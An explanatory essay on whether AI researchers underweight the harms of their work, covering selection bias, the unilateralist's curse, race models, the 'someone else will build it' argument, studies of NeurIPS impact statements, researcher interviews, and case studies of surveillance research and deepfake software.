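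Disclosure had better results in later experiments that let advisers refuse a conflict of interest. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. The 2005 experiment couldn't have shown this, because its advisers had no way to refuse.

Scientific readers may not use disclosures much either. In 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues reported a randomised trial at an American medical journal in which reviewers who saw the authors' declared interests rated manuscripts about the same as reviewers who didn't. A disclosure rule might therefore change what Ruth owns more than how others read her paper. If she had to list her shares in the company that sells her tool, she might sell them before she started writing, though she would still be loyal to the tool.

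## Could harms be underweighted even if no researcher is biased?

Yes, a field can take too much risk even if all its members reason carefully, without bias from money or enthusiasm. People who see little danger may be more likely to join, a single optimist can release a dangerous tool, and most of the harm may fall on others. Competition between developers increases the risk.

### Selection

Suppose that estimates of a risk follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that only people with below-average estimates become AI researchers. The average of the lower half is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the overall average, where the standard deviation measures how widely the estimates spread. On a 100-point scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, researchers would average 34 and everyone else 66.

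No field selects its members so strictly. But most fields take far fewer than half of all people, which increases the effect of even a weak tendency. If one person in 100 joins, and the correlation between perceived risk and the inclination to join is only −0.3, researchers' perceived risk again averages 0.8 standard deviations below the population's.

If the population's estimates scatter evenly around the truth, the typical researcher in these examples underestimates the risk, because people whose honest errors were too low were more likely to join. This happens even if she reasons as well as anyone else. If the population instead exaggerates the risk, the same filter could make researchers more accurate than other people.

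In surveys, AI researchers report roughly as much worry about misuse as the public does. So probably either worry about misuse keeps few people out of the field, or the people who join because they are worried make up for those who stay out.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten teams, including Ruth's, have each built the same flaw-finding tool, and that releasing it would do $4 million more harm than good. Each team estimates this net harm honestly, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million. In units of $4 million, the true value of releasing the tool is −1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.

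A team releases the tool if its estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1 and has a probability of 0.159. If the teams decide independently, the probability that at least one releases the tool is 1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰, or about 0.82. With four teams instead of ten, it is about 0.50. In general, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where N is the number of teams and q is the probability that a given team wrongly thinks the release worthwhile.

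*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect and stressed that it requires neither self-interest nor bias in anyone's estimate. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest of the ten teams' estimates would on average be about +$2.2 million. Outsiders who see the release might conclude that the profession is reckless, although most of the teams judged correctly and held back.

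Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

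The 82% figure depends on the teams' errors being independent, but AI researchers read the same papers and often share the same blind spots. If the correlation between any two teams' errors were 0.5, the probability of a release would be about 54%. If all ten teams made exactly the same error, it would be 16%, the same as for one team.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The teams can share their data and reasoning, though that may spread dangerous information. A team that can't consult the others can ask what the tool is probably worth if everyone else has decided against releasing it, and require a higher estimate before going ahead. In one of their examples, four researchers should each go ahead only if their estimate is at least +1, instead of 0. For Ruth's tool, that rule would cut the chance that at least one of four teams releases it by mistake from 50% to about 9%.

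Teams can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. With ten independent teams, the chance that a majority wrongly favours release is about 0.2%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to people able to carry out a project can be skewed, because those who thought it harmful may never have developed that ability.

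Deferring to the group could silence useful dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may do some good where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

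Existing institutions often catch optimists' mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose software suggests a promising malaria drug but also warns of side effects. She should pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI would combine all three. A blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse. That is true of the teams that demand a higher estimate, but they have to know that they are in such a situation and roughly how many others are too.

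### Harm that falls on others

Now suppose that Ruth alone has the tool and knows that its expected harm is $10 million. Releasing it would earn her a promotion worth $150,000. If criminals used it, she would bear about 1% of the damage through lawsuits and a worse reputation, an expected loss of $100,000. If she counts only her own gains and losses, she releases it.

In general, a researcher who gains b and bears a share s of a harm H goes ahead when b is greater than s × H. Economists call the part of the harm that she doesn't bear an externality. By ignoring it, Ruth gives almost no weight to the harm to others, even though all her figures are right. A law that made her pay for 2% of the damage would change her decision, because her expected cost would rise to $200,000.

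Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same condition to AI companies. A company may release a model too freely if the release wins it users while the harms of misuse fall on people it doesn't compensate. A company that earns money by controlling access may make the opposite error and withhold a model that would have helped defenders, because it doesn't share in their benefit.

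### Races

Competition can create danger even if a disaster would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

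A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, from s to s − ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But disaster also becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each of the n teams wins one time in n, so this loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or take full precautions if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero with full precautions.

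| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Every team knows these odds and makes the best choice it can, given what the others do. With two teams and full enmity, both would be better off if both took full precautions, because each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always be safe.

The race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. If each of the two hostile teams knew its own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

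The model assumes that only one team can win the prize, whereas real companies can come second and still make money. It also covers accidents rather than misuse, but the same reasoning applies to misuse if testing what criminals could do with an AI system delays its launch.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

People in a race often say that their own restraint would change nothing. Glover's essay on this kind of excuse, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003, Polish translation), begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will.

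The simplest form of the argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies to benefits as well as harms. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another team will release the same tool at about the same time if Ruth holds back. The expected harm she adds by releasing it is then only 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. But the benefit she adds also shrinks, from $6 million to $0.6 million, because defenders would probably have got the tool anyway. Her release still does $0.4 million more harm than good. Only Ruth's credit for being first keeps its full value.

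In a stronger version of the argument, the replacement would be worse. Suppose the rival's tool lacks Ruth's safeguards and would cause $15 million in expected harm, and that the rival would drop it if Ruth released hers first. If she holds back, the expected result is 0.9 × ($6 million − $15 million), or −$8.1 million. If she releases her tool, the expected result is −$4 million, so she should release it.

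Anthropic used an argument of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

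This argument works only if someone else is about to build the same thing. Going ahead must also replace the rival's worse version or make it safer, because if the rival releases its tool anyway, criminals can choose between the two. Going ahead must also not encourage others to do the same.

The chance of finding a substitute also depends on who is looking for one. Commey's model assigns each group a rate at which it finds another route to the same capability. Commey notes that nobody has measured the real rates, but with the model's illustrative ones, well-equipped attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, defenders have a 50% chance, and petty criminals have almost none. So "they would have got it anyway" may be true of a foreign intelligence service but wrong about a fraudster, who gains nearly the full benefit of a public release.

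There is also evidence that one company's conduct affects the others. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. A company can presumably lead others away from caution too, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would be what Glover calls a "spiral", in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one, according to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). The notes also mention a fairness objection, that people should sometimes do their part even if it won't affect the outcome.

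### Leaders who warn and build

The heads of the leading AI companies recognize the risk of misuse, even as their companies continue to build more capable models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived biological weapons and called for more safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private name a deadly engineered pathogen as their greatest fear. Their public and private statements therefore seem to match, which is evidence that they aren't withholding their concerns about this risk.

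The leaders may be discounting the harms, since they and their shareholders receive much of the profit, while a pandemic would kill mostly other people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic also abandoned its pledge when keeping it might have become expensive, which fits this explanation.

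Researchers may instead be making a considered bet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained such a bet unusually openly on joining Anthropic, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. Carlsmith doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify the risk of developing superintelligence with present knowledge, and thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway. Carlsmith still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, for example through safety research and support for regulation, and took the job to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith admits that "bad justifications of this form" are easy to give and, in a later comment, accepts that owning shares in the company creates a conflict of interest.

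We can't tell from a leader's estimate of the total risk whether she is discounting the harm her own company adds. Suppose she says that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If she believes the chance would be 22% without her company, continuing is a reasonable bet, but if she believes it would be 18%, she is discounting the two points her company adds.

Her behaviour when others offer to stop would be more informative, because she would no longer have the excuse that someone else will go ahead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, even at the expense of growth. This only weakly supports the idea of a considered bet, because a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it has to delay a product. If a company then refused a fair and enforceable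 agreement, it would be hard to argue that it was a reluctant participant.

### What coordination could change

Even if training rid every researcher of motivated reasoning and fondness for their own tools, the chance of a release in the example of the ten teams would still be 82%, because the teams' estimates were already unbiased. Better evidence that halved the size of their errors would lower the chance to about 21%. But it would not help with the externality or the race, where everyone already knows the odds.

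Coordination changes what developers decide to do. If teams vote, the most optimistic one no longer decides alone, and if developers are liable, they must pay for harm to strangers. In the race model, the danger falls when teams merge or come to trust one another, and an agreement on full precautions would remove it. Anthropic says some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. For example, protecting a model from theft by the world's most capable hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

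The form of coordination matters because giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten teams could block a tool that would do $4 million more good than harm, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would wrongly block it.

Reaching an agreement at all may be the hardest part. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Carlsmith points out that some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. An agreement among willing developers would not stop the others, so it would also need some way to restrain them.

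## What do researchers say about harms in their papers and in interviews?

Researchers seldom mention harms in their papers unless a conference tells them to, and then they usually write something short and general. In interviews, they say the consequences of their work are important, but many admit that they rarely think about them. This helps explain how researchers can say in surveys that they worry about the misuse of AI but pay little attention to the misuse of their own projects.

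When researchers don't mention a harm in a paper, it doesn't always mean they underweighted it. A mathematician who proves that a learning algorithm will eventually settle on an answer may leave out harms because the proof adds none worth mentioning. Papers show how often researchers leave out harms, and interviews give some idea of why.

### Papers written under no requirement

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss harms. The team read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and in 98 of the papers they found no reference to any possible negative effect. One of the other two mentioned the possibility,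 and one discussed it.

Many authors who didn't mention harms also said little about society in general. In 68 papers, authors didn't mention any need in society that their work might serve. Authors mostly justified their work by its performance (96% of papers), by how well it would carry over to new cases (89%) or by its efficiency (84%). But the other 32 papers did mention a social need, sixteen times as many as mentioned a harm. If authors had thought of society as outside their subject, they would have left out benefits about as often as harms.

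Papers may mention harms less often than benefits because researchers overlook the harms or choose to leave them out. Researchers have to persuade reviewers that a paper deserves one of a limited number of places, and describing a benefit helps with that, while describing a harm doesn't. Company money is unlikely to be the main reason, since only 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author from a company, and nearly all the others also didn't mention harms. The sample may exaggerate how often papers omit harms, because highly cited papers often present general methods, whose harms are harder to trace than those of a finished product.

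Research on harms has grown since then, but largely as a speciality. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Papers mainly about AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while papers mainly about AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Together they made up about 12% of the papers in 2025, up from 5% in 2020. Silva and Oduro did not check whether the remaining papers, which include most capability work, mention harms, so the growth doesn't show that capability researchers write about misuse more than they used to.

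Even among the safety papers, only 11% of abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% among the ethics papers. The low figure partly reflects the coding, which left out general references to harmful content and catastrophic risk. An abstract about stopping a chatbot from giving advice on weapons might therefore not count. On misuse specifically, only 12 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about testing models for dangerous abilities or about biological risks, but this count excludes the many such tests that AI companies publish in their own reports.

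*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) uses a broader measure, whether a paper's main question concerns society at all. Of 101,919 AI papers that researchers posted online between 2014 and 2024, 12% did. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities. People from those fields may raise questions that their colleagues would overlook, but researchers who already have a social question in mind are also more likely to invite them. The measure can't show by itself that researchers underweight harms, because it counts papers on benefits, such as diagnosing disease, together with papers on harms, such as fake news.

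### The statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required an impact statement in every paper it published. Because all the authors had been asked about harms, a missing answer is more informative here than in older papers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed possible misuse in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on such questions, and few research teams can afford to employ people who do.

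About 10% of authors opted out, usually by writing that a statement did not apply to their work. The table shows how this varied by subject and employer.

| Papers | Number | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% |
| Applications | 283 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% |
| All authors from universities | 1,163 | 11% |
| Authors from both | 613 | 9% |
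| All authors from companies | 122 | 7% |

Whether a paper included a statement depended far more on its subject than on its authors' employers. The organisers had told researchers submitting very theoretical work that they could opt out, and many of those who did were probably making a fair judgement. Still, three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement.

Company researchers opted out less often than academics, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they avoided the subject of harm to protect their products. But the evidence is thin. Eight of the 122 company papers opted out, compared with the 13 expected at the academic rate, and chance could easily produce that difference. Companies may also publish less pure theory, which could explain part of the gap. And opting out is only the most obvious way to avoid the question, since an author can instead write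 a positive paragraph about benefits.

Ashurst and colleagues measured how positive the statements were by counting synonyms. The average statement used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. It used words for strengths 1.3 times and words for limitations 0.6 times. The team calls this a crude measure. The count would miss a sentence saying that a method could help hospitals, which describes a benefit without using any of the listed words. Some authors may also have confused the new statement with the "broader impact" passages in grant applications, which are meant to advertise benefits. The greater use of positive words is therefore weak evidence that authors were withholding harms.

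The counts also give a rough idea of how often authors thought of deliberate harm. "Malicious" appears 113 times across all the statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy" and 238 for "medical". At most 6% of the statements therefore contain "malicious", but the share that discuss deliberate harm is probably higher, because some authors will have written "misuse" or "bad actors" instead.

### How specific the harms were

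Word counts can't show whether an author had a particular danger in mind. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 NeurIPS broader impact statements and sorted them by theme. The most common themes were efficiency (30%), bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on jobs (6%) and on the media, mainly through fake images and false news (6%), were much less common.

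Authors usually presented efficiency as a benefit, and often as a purely technical one. But capability work includes making AI cheaper, which also makes it cheaper for criminals and secret police. At least one team wrote that its methods could worsen surveillance by making the necessary devices more affordable. Similarly, 17 statements described the work as making a technology available to more people, nearly always as a good thing. In one exception, a team whose method helped people create images pointed out that easier access would also let people make harmful fakes with less technical skill.

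These two statements are useful because they connect a feature of the method to a harm. Others were much vaguer. One team described the benefits of its work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, and added that any such method might have military uses. That is true of every paper on reinforcement learning, so readers learn nothing about this one. Ruth would be just as vague if she wrote only that criminals might misuse her tool, as they might any security software. If she added that her tool can be used without expert knowledge and works on software that many hospitals use, she would show that she had examined the possibility of misuse and not just thought of it.

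Some authors stated outright that their work had no negative effects on society. Others gave reasons. For example, one team argued that its work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved an existing capability without introducing a radically new one. This argument about marginal risk may be correct for each paper, but a hundred small improvements can add up to a large one, and every team involved could make the same argument.

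Theorists in the sample disagreed about the consequences of their work. In 9% of the statements, authors wrote or implied that theoretical work had no foreseeable or no negative consequences. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible effects. One team, for instance, noted that its results could help people design better tools against leaks of private information. Both groups may be right about their own papers, since some theory is closer to practical use. But the fact that a paper is theoretical isn't by itself a good reason to assume that its authors had no effects to discuss.

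Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at who was supposed to prevent the harms. In 24% of statements, authors said who should act, such as the companies and engineers who would apply the method, policymakers, other researchers or occasionally themselves. In another 7%, they recommended a precaution without saying who should take it, and in about two thirds they made no recommendation of this kind. An author who names a harm and leaves it to an unspecified person may be discounting it, because she has recognised the harm without letting it affect her own decision. But she may also be right that an engineer who knows the final product is better placed to deal with it.

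The conditions under which authors wrote also limit what the statements reveal. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one. A vague statement may therefore reflect haste more than concealment. But authors did have some reason to conceal serious dangers, because reviewers could refer a paper to ethics experts and the organisers had warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

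### Ethics statements in language research

Ethics statements in language technology papers show a similar pattern. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) used a program to search 8,048 papers from 2022 and 2023, mostly from the field's main conferences. The program could find ethics statements in only 1,580 of them, about one in five. More than a third of the statements named no ethical concern. Bias, misuse and privacy were among the most common concerns in the rest.

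Most statements contained a disclaimer, typically that the work raised no ethical concerns, that the authors followed their association's code of ethics, or that they had fairly paid their annotators, the people who label data for a study. Such disclaimers can be accurate. Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote in their own statement that they foresaw no major risks, and a collection of ethics statements seems unlikely to help anyone commit a serious crime. But paying annotators fairly is part of how the research was done and has no bearing on what a fraudster could do with the results.

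The team also surveyed 200 people about their concerns. Of these, 59% were ordinary users of language technology and 41% were professionals or advanced users. When asked to rate particular problems, the two groups were equally concerned about bias and misinformation, and ordinary users were slightly more concerned about misuse. The groups differed more when people could raise any concern. About a quarter of ordinary users brought up unemployment, which appears in only ten of the 1,580 ethics statements.

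The survey asked about language technology as a whole, while an ethics statement concerns one paper, so the difference between them doesn't show that researchers overlook unemployment. A researcher may worry that AI will put translators out of work and still reasonably doubt that her new method for detecting sarcasm will contribute. To show that researchers overlook the problem, someone would need to find papers that plausibly threaten jobs and check whether their authors mention the risk.

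### Important but rarely practised

Interviews can reveal more than papers about what researchers were thinking. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine of the interviewees worked mainly on AI or related areas. The interviews covered "unintended consequences", which include accidents and offence to users as well as misuse. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so proactively as part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

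People being interviewed about ethics have an obvious reason to call the subject important, so their unanimous agreement may mean little. Their admissions of neglecting it are more credible because they have no such reason to make them.

Researchers neglect harms mostly because they overlook them. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees recalled at least one time their own work had unintended consequences during testing or after release. One doctoral student's group put a demonstration of its system online, expecting the small audience that research prototypes usually get. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the student spent nights repairing it and answering critics. "We never thought people would have had such an explosive discussion," the student said.

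The interviewees gave two main reasons for not looking ahead. They had no established procedure for it, so the subject came up only by chance, such as when a colleague raised a doubt in a meeting. They were also under pressure to publish. A professor of machine learning described wanting to keep going and get results rather than stop to think about consequences. Do and colleagues identify this as what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Both reasons could affect even a researcher who has no particular enthusiasm for the technology and owns no shares in it.

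Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, found much the same in companies. In summer 2023 they interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. One said their team held several scheduled sessions to think up positive effects of its research, but discussed negative ones only if somebody happened to mention them. Sixteen of the 25 said they began to consider the impact statement only when a paper was nearly due.

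The interviews also help explain the disclaimers about fair pay. All but two of the company researchers confused protecting the people who take part in a study with preventing harm from its results. When Deng and colleagues asked one of them for an example of the team trying to assess harm to society, the researcher talked about participants' privacy. Several academics told Do and colleagues that they relied on their university's review board to catch bad consequences. American rules direct these boards to protect participants and bar them from considering a study's effects on society. A researcher who misunderstands this may overlook a harm because she thinks the board has already checked for it.

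### Reasons to think the harm is small

Some researchers had thought about harm but concluded that their own work would cause little. One argument was that they meant well. "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful," one of the academics said. This argument confuses a tool's purpose with its possible uses, since other people can misuse a tool whatever its maker intended.

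Another argument was that nobody would bother to misuse the work. A language researcher said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale would probably choose a different model. This may well be true, in which case the marginal risk is small. But many of the academics believed that their research was too early or too obscure to need scrutiny, and none could say when it would start to need any. Researchers who always leave that question for later may never ask it. Do and colleagues had deliberately chosen people whose work could lead to systems for the public, and nine of the 20 had already released one.

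A computational biologist at a company immediately thought of biological weapons, but no other harms, and dismissed the concern on the grounds that such weapons are hard to build and the government would notice. This could underestimate the risk, since it assumes that the authorities would detect every attempt, but it could also be a fair judgement about one particular project. The biologist had overlooked less dramatic harms, and identified some accidental ones after working through a list of questions about the research with Deng and colleagues.

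### Leaving it to someone else

Many company researchers believed that their work affects society only when it becomes part of a product, so they thought the product team should deal with any harm. One said it would be unfair to expect researchers to prevent harm when the product people were the ones misusing the research. Some had little choice but to leave harm to the product team, because confidentiality agreements kept them from learning whether a product would use their work.

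But product teams don't necessarily take over the task. One researcher wrote a paper on the limitations of an AI model that describes images. By the time the paper appeared, the product team had already built the model into new features to meet its quarterly goal. Everyone involved could say that someone else was better placed to act, which resembles the displacement of responsibility in Bandura's list. Academics could point to even more people, and some described colleagues who left the social effects of their work to policymakers.

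One doctoral student told Do and colleagues about a project that had made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The student had not foreseen this, but came to terms with it because it was partly why the project was funded. This kind of thinking may amount to discounting harm.

Contact with products can also make researchers more careful. One company team ignored possible harms while its work was largely theoretical, but began to ask what could go wrong once products used its systems. Others said they prioritized research that was about to reach customers. This may be one reason company authors didn't opt out of the NeurIPS statements more often than academics. But working on products also brings pressure to hurry. Another researcher's team had developed a computer-vision program that treated gender as strictly male or female. The team wanted to deal with the problem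 before releasing the program, but the product manager pushed for speed.

### Keeping quiet

Readers can almost never tell from a paper whether its author withheld concerns about harm, but some researchers described doing so in interviews. A junior researcher at a company was working on a program that swaps faces in images and had considered how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but never raised the concern at work. "I don't want to be a buzz killer when my manager is very excited," the researcher explained. Another junior researcher mostly told colleagues how the research could help them, and worried that discussing its harms would get in the way of their own career. A more experienced researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged people from telling managers about possible harms.

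In these cases the incentive affected what people said more than what they believed. The face-swapping researcher would probably have expressed concern about misuse in an anonymous survey, which may partly explain why surveys find so little difference between companies and universities. A handful of accounts can't show how common such silence is. Deng and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal contacts and company mailing lists, and several worked on responsible AI, so the interviewees were probably more alert to harms than most of their coworkers.

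Academics also have reasons not to report harms. One told Do and colleagues that grant applicants usually describe the impact of their research positively because they want the money. Two others discovered harmful consequences only after publishing, and felt obliged to tell their readers. They found they could not revise their papers without withdrawing them or adding a substantial amount of new research, and neither managed to publish the warning.

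## When misuse could be checked afterwards, had the builders foreseen it?

In some well-known cases, the builders had foreseen the misuse and carried on. Many computer-vision researchers wrote openly that their methods could detect or track people, and the developers of a face-swapping program knew that people used such software to make fake pornography. But the drug designers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never thought about misuse. OpenAI may have overestimated the risk in 2019, when it held back a language model for fear of misuse that it then didn't find.

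Unlike surveys, cases with a known outcome can in principle show whether researchers' worries are accurate. But the record of what the builders expected is often incomplete, and the outcome is rarely entirely clear.

### Computer vision and surveillance

Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traces where computer vision research ends up by linking more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers date from 1990 to 2020. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

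Six members of the team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of information about people that the technology extracted.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal information | 1% | 5% |
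| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things other than people | 1% | 1% |

The team then drew up a list of words that signalled such targets, and counted any patent containing one or more of them as a surveillance patent. They checked each word by reading ten random patents that used it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. Among papers cited by any patent, surveillance patents cited 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s. Patents also cited more papers overall, so the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to 1,840.

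These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. Kalluri and colleagues count as surveillance any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people. Software that helps a car avoid pedestrians could count, along with software that helps secret police follow dissidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition that centres on algorithms such as facial recognition, and notes that even these often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging friends in photographs. The headline of Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a news item about the Nature paper, describes most computer-vision research as "for spying on people". That goes well beyond the data, because a patent describes a possible product and doesn't show that anyone built it or hurt anybody with it.

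Kalluri and colleagues argue that the papers' authors fully anticipated the surveillance, because the study relies on what authors and patent-holders reported. This is convincing for some papers. One lists "people monitoring in public areas" among the uses of its method, so its authors can't have overlooked it. They may have discounted the harm to the people being watched, or thought of monitoring as a benefit, as a shopkeeper with a security camera would.

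The argument is weaker for papers on general methods. The 79% figure depends on words in the patents, which other people typically wrote years later. The team also found that some papers with no mention of data about people led to patents for monitoring people. The researchers who wrote those papers may never have considered that use.

The papers' wording makes it harder to tell whether the builders foresaw misuse. Authors often used "objects" to include people. In one paper, the text mentioned only objects, but tiny labels in a figure included "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of the team, told 404 Media for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. It may also be ordinary shorthand, since a program can use the same calculation to find a person as to find a car. Either way,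 a reader may have to study the figures to learn whether a method could help someone follow a crowd.

### Face-swapping software

The developers of open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, are a useful comparison because many of them work without pay. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in a program for making deepfakes, videos in which AI puts one person's face on another's body. No company backed the project, though some interviewees made deepfakes professionally.

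The misuse was easy to see. The project grew out of code posted anonymously on a Reddit forum that the site later banned under its policy against involuntary pornography. A 2019 study that Widder and colleagues cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

The project's leaders responded by publishing a statement against unethical uses, refusing to help anyone make pornography and banning people who asked. But they decided against building restrictions into the program, such as a nudity filter. They argued that anyone could remove a filter from open-source code, and that users would move to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical rules. They also pointed to rival programs. One leader, discussing the software's likely use in an attempt to influence an election, said the people responsible would otherwise have found another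 app.

The leaders were right that a filter wouldn't stop a skilled programmer, but many people who make fake pornography aren't skilled programmers. One interviewee pointed out that such users "just want the end result" and thought restrictions "would stop a lot of people already". The leaders' argument shows that a filter would be imperfect, not that it would be useless. Some interviewees also took comfort in how much effort a realistic deepfake required, but one developer said he aimed to make the technology "as accessible as possible", which would remove that safeguard if he succeeded.

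One leader sometimes learned from crash reports, the automatic records of what a program was doing when it failed, that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to read such details, which he called "not important for what I'm doing", and used the reports to improve the program. This looks like discounting, because he knew about the harm and had decided it wouldn't affect his work. He also resembles the players in the experiments who chose not to find out how their decision would affect a stranger.

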